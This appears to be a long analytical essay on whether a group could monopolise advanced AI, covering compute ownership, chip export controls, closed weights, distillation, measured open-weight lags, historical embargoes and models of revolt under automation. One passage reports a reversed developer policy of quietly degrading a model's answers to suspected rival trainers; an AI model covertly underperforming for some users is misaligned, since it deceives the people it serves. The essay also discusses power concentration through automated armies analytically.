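Most of the chips end up in the data centres of five American companies, which own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Their combined share was 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, which puts Google's share alone at about a quarter. Epoch AI's best guess is that the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, out of about 16 million in operation. So these developers, which have some of the best models, could lose access to compute if the companies they rent it from wanted it for themselves.

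Most others cannot afford to train a frontier model. Training a new one costs billions of dollars in total, according to the computer scientist Andy Konwinski in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. A company with the money and the chips can usually build a data centre in one to three years.

Restricting electricity would be a weak way to keep a large country from using AI chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts of power. China's power plants can generate more than 3,000 gigawatts, so nobody could stop China from powering whatever chips it had. A smaller country or a new company, however, might wait years for a grid connection.

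### Why compute is easier to withhold than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why governments can control compute. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them. Officials can count chips and measure their performance. Finally, few companies supply the chips.

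Chips are also what economists call rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others. A chip being used for one company's training run isn't available for another's, whereas any number of people can use copies of the same model weights.

Control of compute has to be renewed, however. Chips wear out, and better ones make them obsolete even sooner. Epoch AI notes that the stock grows so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up most of it even if chips lasted forever. If the stock grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the share of it less than $n$ years old is

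$$1 - g^{-n}.$$

If the world's stock of AI compute doubles every year, three quarters of it is less than two years old. A country that owns 10% of the stock and then can't buy any more will own 2.5% two years later, even if all its chips still work. If it can then buy a tenth of all new chips for another two years, its share recovers to about 8%. An embargo therefore works quickly, but a two-year lapse in enforcement undoes most of its effect.

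The embargo also needs several governments to agree, because no country makes every part. Washington pressed the Dutch government to block the sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, and no such machine has reached China since. This success depended on the Dutch agreeing. If five governments had to cooperate and each had an independent 3% chance per year of dropping out, the arrangement would have about an even chance of ending within five years. China has some leverage over the supply chain too. *Chip Wars Update*, a partisan blog post by kdwalmsley, reports that China put export restrictions on a German firm that uses Chinese rare earths to make coating materials for ASML.

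### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but has changed how strictly it does so. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip somewhat behind the best, to approved Chinese customers. From January 2026, officials judged each application separately. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, and chips that passed through the United States for testing incurred a 25% tariff.

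By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the export of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report summarised in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). An H200 has about the same peak computing power as an H100. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of a world total of about 16 million H100 equivalents, so those licences alone could have roughly doubled their compute.

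Most of that increase had not happened by November, partly because Beijing didn't want it. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Beijing restricts these imports so that Chinese companies will buy domestic chips, because it fears depending on America. Washington had also limited the trade, for fear of strengthening China. Nvidia then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, without explaining why.

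A ban on shipping chips doesn't stop anyone from renting them abroad. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected rented foreign compute to make up a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. A new American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters in China, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that puts the limit at about 750 H100s. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues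 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt in these five countries if the exporter reports the sale.

The president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". But the limit applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so a Chinese company could perhaps evade it by renting 700 chips in each of twenty unconnected data centres. Chips spread out this way would be little use for a large training run, which needs thousands working closely together, but they could be enough to run finished models for customers. The rule also depends on data centres finding out who ultimately owns their customers.

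Some chips reach China illegally. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) names Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models. The patterns suggest the models were trained on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never let Nvidia sell to China. If the method is sound, the patterns are good evidence that Chinese developers used the chips but poor evidence of smuggling, because a Blackwell chip rented in Malaysia would presumably leave the same pattern as one smuggled into Shenzhen.

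### How controls encourage substitutes

Chinese chipmakers supplied 41% of China's market for AI servers in 2025, or 1.65 million of some 4 million chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Nvidia's share was 55%, down from the 95% it claimed before the export controls. Because Chinese chips are weaker, these chip counts overstate how much of Nvidia's computing power China has replaced. In the last quarter of 2025, Huawei, China's leading chip designer, shipped computing power equal to 132,000 H100s, while Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million worldwide.

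Gaps in export controls helped China acquire advanced chipmaking machines. A Washington think tank estimates that Chinese factories have 343 of ASML's immersion DUV machines, according to the Russian-language article *Китайские чипмейкеры накопили 343 иммерсионных DUV-сканера* (2026). Of these, 270 are a model that ASML could ship to China without a licence until September 2024. China bought about 70% of ASML's immersion machines in 2024 and 68% in 2025. The think tank wants a ban on further sales, as well as restrictions on spare parts and servicing that would make the machines China already has less useful over time.

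China is also starting to make its own immersion lithography machines. Sterling reports in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that there are plans for five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the 131 that ASML shipped in 2025. He quotes Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher on China, as saying that American controls "created a business case for Chinese lithography". A Chinese chipmaker that could freely buy from ASML would have little reason to accept a worse machine. In Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026), ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, agrees that losing access gives China more motivation but says it still has a very long way to go. He has an interest in both claims, since the first discourages new restrictions and the second reassures investors.

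A strict ban sets rivals back immediately, but it also makes them build a supply chain that the controlling group can't cut off. A looser ban keeps rivals dependent on the group but gives them compute. The strict ban is better if a lead of a few years would be decisive. If the group wants to stay in control for generations, a strict ban mostly delays the point at which rivals have their own compute.

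### What a lead in compute is worth

The value of withholding chips also depends on how much worse AI gets with less compute. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a leader whose effective compute (the amount of hardware adjusted for better chips and methods) grows as $b^t$ with an outsider whose compute grows more slowly, as $a^t$. If $P(C)$ is performance with compute $C$, they ask whether

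$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0) \right] = 0.$$

If performance has a maximum, as a test score does, the gap always closes, because the leader gets near 100% first and the outsider follows. If performance $P$ has no maximum, the gap closes only when $P$ grows more slowly than $\log \log C$, under a mild condition on how smoothly $P$ grows. The length of the tasks an AI system can complete has no obvious maximum, and the leader stays ahead on that measure.

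The same research can support opposite conclusions about whether exclusion works, depending on the task. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. That may be a poor return on short tasks, but it can make a large difference on long ones. If a task has 1,000 steps and any error ruins it, a model that fails at one step in 1,000 completes the task 37% of the time, and one with half that error rate completes it 61% of the time. That difference could matter a great deal in a contest between hackers, but either model would do for someone who wants a letter translated.

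### Closed weights and selected users

Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell only the output. They can refuse a customer or close an account, which they could not do with an open-weight model. In 2026 they reserved their strongest cyber models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber, for vetted organisations.

Reserving a dangerous skill for vetted users is more precise than an export ban, because a company can withhold that skill and still sell the rest. It is also more fragile. Anyone who got past the safeguards on Anthropic's public model would have at least some of the capabilities the company reserves for vetted users. The restriction becomes pointless once somebody publishes the weights of a model that is equally good at hacking.

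Customers can also learn from a model without stealing it, through distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report, carried by China's state-run Global Times, that limits on distillation and tighter access to Nvidia chips could widen the gap between Chinese and American models through 2027. But a seller can't easily tell a competitor from an ordinary heavy user. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a rival system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski fears a "permissioned frontier", in which a few companies decide who may work on frontier AI.

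The American government now does less to protect model weights than chips. According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule removed an export control on the weights of the most advanced models, which was part of an earlier regulation that the government had never enforced. The companies that own the weights are now mostly responsible for keeping them secret, although the government showed in June 2026 that it can still intervene directly. Port officials can look for shipments of chips, but not for files sent over the internet.

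### Three earlier bans

In the eighteenth century Britain tried to keep its industrial methods at home. From 1718 it punished people who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers, and in 1774 it banned the export of machinery for making cotton and linen. But people still carried the methods abroad in memory. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines, sailed to the United States in 1789 without drawings. By the end of 1790 he had working copies of the machines in Rhode Island. A German mill had started using Arkwright's methods several years earlier.

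Arkwright had opened his first water-powered mill in 1771, so the Americans were about 19 years behind and the Germans about 13. The bans probably caused only part of these delays, since other countries also had fewer mechanics and less capital. Parliament let artisans emigrate from 1824 and ended the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. Like Slater, an AI researcher who changes employers can carry a training method in his head. But Slater could build his machines with local carpenters and smiths, whereas an engineer who leaves ASML still needs mirrors that only Zeiss can make.

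The American atomic monopoly had a physical bottleneck more like AI's. After 1945 the United States kept secret how to design a bomb and make the uranium or plutonium for it, and it worked with Britain to buy up uranium ore. In 1946 Congress cut off even Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb, but it took four. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had given Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Historians often estimate that spying saved it a year or two. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, just as someone who has stolen a model's weights still needs chips.

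Eighty years after the first atomic bomb, only nine states have nuclear weapons, although the basic physics is public. This suggests that control of a scarce material can hold back most outsiders for decades, even if it can't stop a determined great power. But the comparison overstates how well exclusion would work for AI, because many countries that could have built a bomb decided they were safer without one, whereas almost every country and company has a commercial reason to want better AI.

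CoCom, a committee of the United States and its allies, is the closest precedent for today's chip controls. From 1949 to 1994 it restricted the Soviet bloc's access to weapons and to civilian goods with military uses, including computers and machine tools. Soviet agents bought these goods through front companies in neutral countries, and some firms in member states broke the rules. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine sold computer-controlled milling machines to a Soviet shipyard. American officials said the machines helped make submarine propellers quieter.

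The Soviet bloc copied IBM's System/360 computers, announced in 1964, and released its first versions in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Copying kept the bloc roughly a computer generation behind, but central planning also slowed its industry, so nobody can say how much of the delay was due to CoCom's export controls. The AI frontier also keeps advancing, so a rival that can only copy will always be behind.

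China, however, is much better placed to resist an embargo than the Soviet Union was. It makes a large share of the world's electronics and is a valuable customer. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government gives up far more by joining an embargo than CoCom's members did by refusing to sell to the Soviet Union. Those members maintained their embargo for 45 years, largely because they feared the Soviet Union, and ended it less than three years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

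## How quickly outsiders catch up

Export controls and closed weights delay outsiders but don't stop them, so a leader's exclusive position lasts only as long as the delay, unless the leader keeps renewing it. Part of that delay can be measured using open-weight models, because outsiders can do at least what the best of these models can do.

### Measured lags

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. The gap between those two dates averaged four months, compared with Epoch AI's earlier figure of three months for 2023 to October 2025.

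The "clearly better" test is lenient toward open models. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the data, and counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag for 2026 rises from four months to six. That difference is larger than the change in the lag since 2025. In a separate comparison by country, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

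The Beijing company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it and concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and that its overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking skills. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI put the lag at six to ten months for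 most of 2025, so outsiders seem to have gained ground. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in October 2026 for the newer GLM-5.3, on a different set of cyber tests. The narrowing may have stopped, or the two sets of tests may give different results.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. A model can do well on those benchmarks without matching the most dangerous hacking skills, so the release doesn't show that Amodei was wrong.

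### What the measurements miss

Public tests probably make outsiders' lag look shorter than it is. Developers can tune a model to these tests, and the answers can leak into its training data. On a public test of fixing software bugs, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Part of GLM-5.2's drop may come from the task itself, since Anthropic's Opus 4.8 also dropped from 87% to 61%.

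The most important omission is unreleased models. Suppose a leading laboratory finishes each model six months before releasing it, while outsiders publish theirs at once. If outsiders are four months behind the released models, they are ten months behind the laboratory's newest one. Outsiders may also hold models back, so the real gap is wider than the measured one only if the leaders hold theirs back longer. Employees' accounts of far more powerful models inside Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that the leaders do, though nobody outside those companies can check how much longer.

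The lag also depends on which advances fall in the period. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It warns that its results for GLM-5.2 can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

### How capability spreads

Outsiders can invent better methods themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether this and other routes could make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A shortage of chips pushes developers to find ways to use compute more efficiently, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has found several. But testing a new method at scale takes a lot of compute. The leaders can also hire more of the best people, and OpenAI and Anthropic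 pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for prices. So outsiders probably don't innovate faster than the leaders.

Outsiders can also copy the leaders. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information was public. Several companies followed OpenAI within months after it released the first reasoning model, a type of model that works through a problem in steps before answering. Once competitors know that something is possible, they know where to put their effort. Researchers also take methods with them when they change employers, but they move to the leaders as well as away from them, and the leaders can read whatever outsiders publish.

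Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, helps outsiders more than it helps the leader. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI's Anson Ho tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute an outsider needs severalfold, but less than tenfold. The savings shrink for small models. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science, while models trained on its answers scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. A leader can prevent distillation by keeping its best models to itself, but it then loses the revenue from selling them.

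Outsiders who steal the leader's model weights catch up immediately. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. But the thieves fall behind again as soon as the leader trains something better. If they can't improve the stolen model, they will be a year behind after a year, but with good researchers they could use it to help train the next one and might keep up without any further theft.

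### The falling cost of an old capability

Better algorithms reduce the compute that a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate that this requirement falls 2.8-fold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the gain at about threefold a year. It also cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements after the main training, such as better prompting and the use of tools, add a further threefold gain each year, which would bring the total to about ninefold. The estimates differ mostly in what they count, and a sixfold gain a year is a reasonable middle case.

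However, an average may overstate how quickly outsiders catch up. Fogelson and colleagues cite research finding that many algorithmic improvements save more in large training runs than in small ones, so a leader with more compute gains more from the same discovery.

If an outsider has $1/R$ of the leader's compute, the requirement falls by a factor of $a$ each year, and the outsider's own compute grows by a factor of $c$, it reaches the leader's present level after

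$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln (a c)}$$

years. Take an outsider with a hundredth of the leader's compute. If its compute stays the same and the requirement falls threefold a year, it needs 4.2 years. If the requirement falls sixfold, it needs 2.6 years. If the requirement falls threefold and the outsider's compute also grows fivefold a year, it needs 1.7 years.

The leader also advances during that time. Suppose its compute grows fivefold a year and its efficiency improves at the same threefold rate, so its effective compute grows 15-fold a year. When the outsider with a fixed amount of compute reaches the leader's old level after 4.2 years, the leader has about 85,000 times as much effective compute as the outsider. If the outsider's compute also grows fivefold a year, the leader's advantage stays at 100-fold and the outsider remains 1.7 years behind indefinitely.

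A blogger writing as scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the outsider's current level from how long the outsider will take to reach the leader's current level. The leader was at the level of the outsider with fixed compute 1.7 years ago, but that outsider needs another 4.2 years to reach the leader's current level. All the lags measured above are of the first kind, so a lag of four months doesn't mean that outsiders will have today's best capabilities in four months.

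Outsiders seem to have done better than their compute alone would allow. By the same arithmetic, an outsider with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about ten months behind if growth is 15-fold a year, but Epoch AI measured a lag of four to six months. Copying and distillation could explain the difference, and so could tuning to public tests.

### When an old level is enough

An outsider who stays permanently behind may still have everything it needs. Gundlach and colleagues make this argument with the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They assume that with training compute $C$ the loss is

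$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7.$$

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. A leader starts by spending \$1,000 on a training run and increases this about 3.6-fold a year, while an outsider spends \$1,000 every year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. By the equations, the gap in loss peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the leader is spending about 70 times as much. After ten years the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much, but the gap has shrunk to 0.09. After 20 years it is 0.01. The leader couldn't get that far, because its training run would cost about \$110 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. If its spending had to level off earlier, the outsider would catch up sooner.

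The evidence for this convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap in test scores between cheap models and the best ones had narrowed sharply when they compared models by the price of using them, but seemed constant or growing when they compared models by size. They also limit the argument to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and are unsure whether it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate. This limitation is serious because developers now rely on trial and error to train models to reason.

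Fogelson and colleagues generalised the argument to any performance with a ceiling, and the same skill can often be measured with a ceiling or without one. They illustrate this with the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time, which the research organisation METR measures. The leader's task length doubles every seven months, and an outsider with a fixed budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Both start in March 2023 with tasks of about six minutes. Their equations then give these figures, which are an illustration and not a forecast:

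| Years from start | Leader's task length | Outsider's task length | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Outsider's success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 15 | 5.4 million hours | 1,750 hours | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

After ten years the outsider is four and a half years behind the leader and falling further behind every month, but it does a one-hour job almost as well. By then a group would have lost any monopoly on one-hour jobs, but it would still be far ahead if its power depended on projects that take thousands of hours.

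Much ordinary work seems to need only a limited level of AI capability. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. This suggests that a controlling group would struggle to keep AI's economic benefits to itself unless it also stopped others from publishing model weights.

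Contests are different, because the result depends on how good the opponent is. Any cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so nobody can monopolise superhuman chess against humans. But a player with the phone would still lose to a stronger program. In the rating system that Fogelson and colleagues describe, a player with strength $\gamma_i$ beats one with strength $\gamma_j$ with probability

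$$\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j},$$

so a player ten times as strong wins 91% of the time. If only the top rank earns a reward, as with a government contract for the best model, even a tiny lead could take all of it.

An older level of AI capability can be enough even in a contest, if the other side is slow. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users, so the attacker didn't need the best model, just one that could finish before the update arrived.

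Keeping methods secret would slow outsiders down, but where performance has a ceiling, they would still catch up eventually as long as they made some progress of their own. However, the gap usually grows before it shrinks. Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window", in which a responsible developer could work out safety procedures and a less responsible one could accumulate power. A group that used those years to disarm its rivals would no longer have to worry about them catching up.

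### When AI does the research

All of this assumes that everyone continues to progress at a steady rate. Once AI can do AI research, the leader's better models could help it build even better ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster. Once AI's contribution is comparable to that of humans, total research effort would start to grow much faster. Epoch AI adds that a company with more compute can run more AI researchers, which could widen its lead in capability even if the ratio of its compute to its rivals' stayed the same.

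Whether a small lead grows depends on whether progress becomes faster than exponential. In exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time. Suppose instead that a developer's capability first doubles in 12 months, that each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, and that a follower goes through the same stages six months later.

| Years | Leader, constant doubling time | Leader's advantage | Leader, shrinking doubling time | Leader's advantage |
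|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times the start | 1.4 times the follower | 2 times the start | 1.4 times the follower |
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.4 | 17 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.4 | 150 | 3.5 |
| 4.5 | 23 | 1.4 | 1,300 | 8.6 |

If the doubling time kept shrinking in this way, capability would become infinite after five years, which is impossible, so growth must slow before then. Until it does, the leader's advantage keeps growing even though the follower is never more than six months behind, so a steady lag in months doesn't rule out that the leader's position is getting stronger.

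Progress could also slow. If each doubling of capability took 20% longer than the last, because the easy improvements came first, capability would grow 14-fold in five years instead of 32-fold. The leader's advantage would shrink from 1.4-fold to about 1.2-fold. So for the lead to run away, AI's help with research would have to increase faster than the remaining problems get harder.

A shortage of compute for experiments could prevent this. Epoch AI notes that most compute spending at AI companies goes on experiments, and a thousand new AI researchers would have to share the same chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself predicts less acceleration in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, and more in mathematics and computer science. AI research has both fast and slow parts, since an AI system can write the code for an experiment in minutes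 but may then wait weeks for the results. Outsiders would also learn from the leader's discoveries, unless the leader kept both its methods and models secret.

### Evidence from 2026

Epoch AI's informed opinion in April 2026, though not a measurement, was that leading AI developers' gains from using AI in their own research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". It expected this to change within a few years.

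The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a rough test of whether AI progress is accelerating. Fogelson and colleagues say the index is roughly proportional to the logarithm of compute, so steady exponential growth should make it rise in a straight line, and faster-than-exponential growth should make it curve upwards. By Epoch AI's scores, it rose about 8 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and about 15 points a year from then until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Progress clearly became faster, but within the second period the index rose at about 18 points a year in the months before GPT-5's release in August 2025, and at about 13 afterwards. This looks more like a single step up, around the time reasoning models arrived, than continuing acceleration. The scores are uncertain by several points, so a small further increase in the rate is still possible.

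The lags show little sign of a runaway lead either. The overall lag grew from three months to four, but AISI's figures for hacking moved in the outsiders' favour. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. He knows the Chinese side well, but he can't see the Americans' unreleased models. If automated research started to accelerate at a leading company, the effects would appear first in those models, and public measurements would detect them only after the company released the models.

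## The power of the excluded population

Before modern machinery, rulers lived on the work of the people they ruled. Peasants grew the food, paid the taxes and filled the army, so a king whose subjects starved or fled became poorer and easier to invade. Industrial states needed their people even more, because they wanted literate workers, trained soldiers and taxes on millions of wages. That need gave people some influence even where they couldn't vote. AI could take that influence away by making people unnecessary to their rulers, a condition Stead and Hobbs call human redundancy.

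### When revolt pays

In *Our Argument*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) distinguish two kinds of political power. De jure power comes from institutions, such as a party's power to set taxes after winning an election. De facto power is what a group can do to others by force. In a dictatorship, the elite have all the de jure power, but the citizens outnumber them and can sometimes threaten to overthrow the government.

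Acemoglu (2024), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, reduces the citizens' choice to one inequality. Let $\theta$ be the elite's share of income and $\mu$ the share of output that a revolt would destroy for good. The citizens receive $1-\theta$ now. After a revolt they would share everything that was left, $1-\mu$. Revolt therefore pays when

$$\theta > \mu.$$

To avoid a revolt, the elite must leave citizens at least as well off as they would be after one. This is called the revolution constraint. Suppose the elite take 70% of income and a revolt would destroy 40% of output. The citizens have 30% now and would have 60% afterwards, so a revolt would double their income. If it would destroy 80% of output, they would be left with only 20% and would be better off not revolting.

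Acemoglu assumes that revolts always succeed. If one succeeds only with probability $p$, and failed rebels get nothing, it pays when

$$p > \frac{1-\theta}{1-\mu}.$$

With the same numbers, the citizens need a better than 50% chance of winning. If failed rebels kept half their old income, a one-in-three chance would be enough.

AI could change every term in this formula. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho warns that, without measures such as competition policy, AI could produce far more inequality than anyone has experienced. If the elite's share rose to 95%, revolt would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 8%. So automation that enriches its owners makes revolt more attractive, unless it also makes revolt much less likely to succeed.

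AI could also make victory worth less to the rebels, because its owners can delete a model's weights, while landlords could not destroy their land. If AI produced 90% of output and its owners could disable it before the rebels reached the data centre, the rebels would inherit only the other 10%. Even if the elite took 95% of output, leaving everyone else 5%, a revolt would again need a 50% chance of success to be worthwhile.

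To prevent a revolt, the elite have to leave the citizens at least $p(1-\mu)$ of output. If a revolt has a 10% chance of success ($p$) and would destroy 40% of output ($\mu$), the minimum is 6%. In an economy that AI had made ten times larger, 6% would be twice what the citizens had when they received 30% of the old one. A secure group could therefore keep people fairly comfortable while giving up only a small share of output. The elites in Fortress World had too little oil and water to do this.

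### Why nobody believes the promises

An elite that faces a revolt can offer citizens money, but the citizens can't count on the payments continuing, because the elite no longer has a reason to pay once the danger has passed. Serious threats are rare because people have to organise, turn the organisation into a force, and face an army that is unable or unwilling to stop them.

In Acemoglu's model, the citizens can threaten revolt in any given year with probability $q$, and the elite pay only in those years. Suppose the most they can transfer is 40% of output, and people value next year's income at $\beta = 0.95$ of this year's. For citizens who start with 30%, the offer is worth as much as a steady share of

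$$30 + 40\,(1 - \beta(1-q))$$

per cent. If the threat returns in one year out of ten, this comes to about 36%, far below the 60% they could take by revolting. Money alone prevents the revolt only if the threat returns in at least 74% of years. The citizens can get somewhat more by threatening to punish a broken promise at their next opportunity, but Acemoglu shows that this too has a limit.

Sharing power makes the promise credible, because voters will set next year's taxes themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that Britain's elite extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 for this reason. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, said he was "reforming to preserve and not to overthrow". Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and rivalry within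 the elite probably helped, but think the fear of revolution mattered most.

In their model, people who can often threaten revolt are less likely to win the vote. A frequent threat makes the elite's promises of future payments believable, so the elite can buy peace without giving up power. They suggest this may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party, created a welfare state.

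AI could make the commitment problem worse. If everyone expected AI to end the threat of revolt for good, $q$ would fall to zero and promises of future payments would be worth little. A promise to share power might not be believable either. Acemoglu and Robinson explain that democracies tend to last because parties and unions fight to keep them, and because the majority may gain more control over the army. A group with an automated army could cancel elections despite these protections. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) argues that democracy costs the elite more in very unequal societies, so the group might also have more reason to cancel them. The excluded would then have the most reason to revolt shortly before the group became secure, while they still could.

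This theory has a large gap because it treats the citizens as one person. In *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, Apolte (2010) criticises Acemoglu and Robinson for ignoring the collective action problem among rebels, who each risk prison or death for gains that those who stay at home would share. Acemoglu and Robinson avoid the problem by assuming that victorious rebels can deny a share to anyone who didn't take part. That might work for looted land, but not for free elections, which people who stayed at home can vote in too.

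Apolte's objection seems right. North Korea has had extreme inequality for decades without a successful revolt, while Russia's income inequality was only middling for its time just before the 1905 revolution. The revolution constraint shows when people would gain from a revolt, but this is a poor predictor of when they will start one. Even if people would gain from revolting together, a ruler can prevent it by making each of them afraid to go first.

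### How many supporters a ruler needs

Even a ruler who fears no revolt has to keep some people loyal. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow set out selectorate theory, which explains a ruler's conduct by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep.

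Suppose a ruler has $10 billion a year to spend on staying in power. If the ruler needs 1,000 supporters, each can get $10 million. If the ruler needs 10 million supporters, each can get only $1,000, and building roads and hospitals they can all use would please them more. Rulers therefore tend to buy loyalty with private payments when they need few supporters and with public services when they need many.

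The size of the selectorate also affects loyalty. If the ruler draws those 1,000 supporters from a million candidates, a supporter who helps a challenger has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of a place in the next coalition. If there are only 2,000 candidates, the chance is one in two. A ruler is safest with a small coalition and many people who could replace its members.

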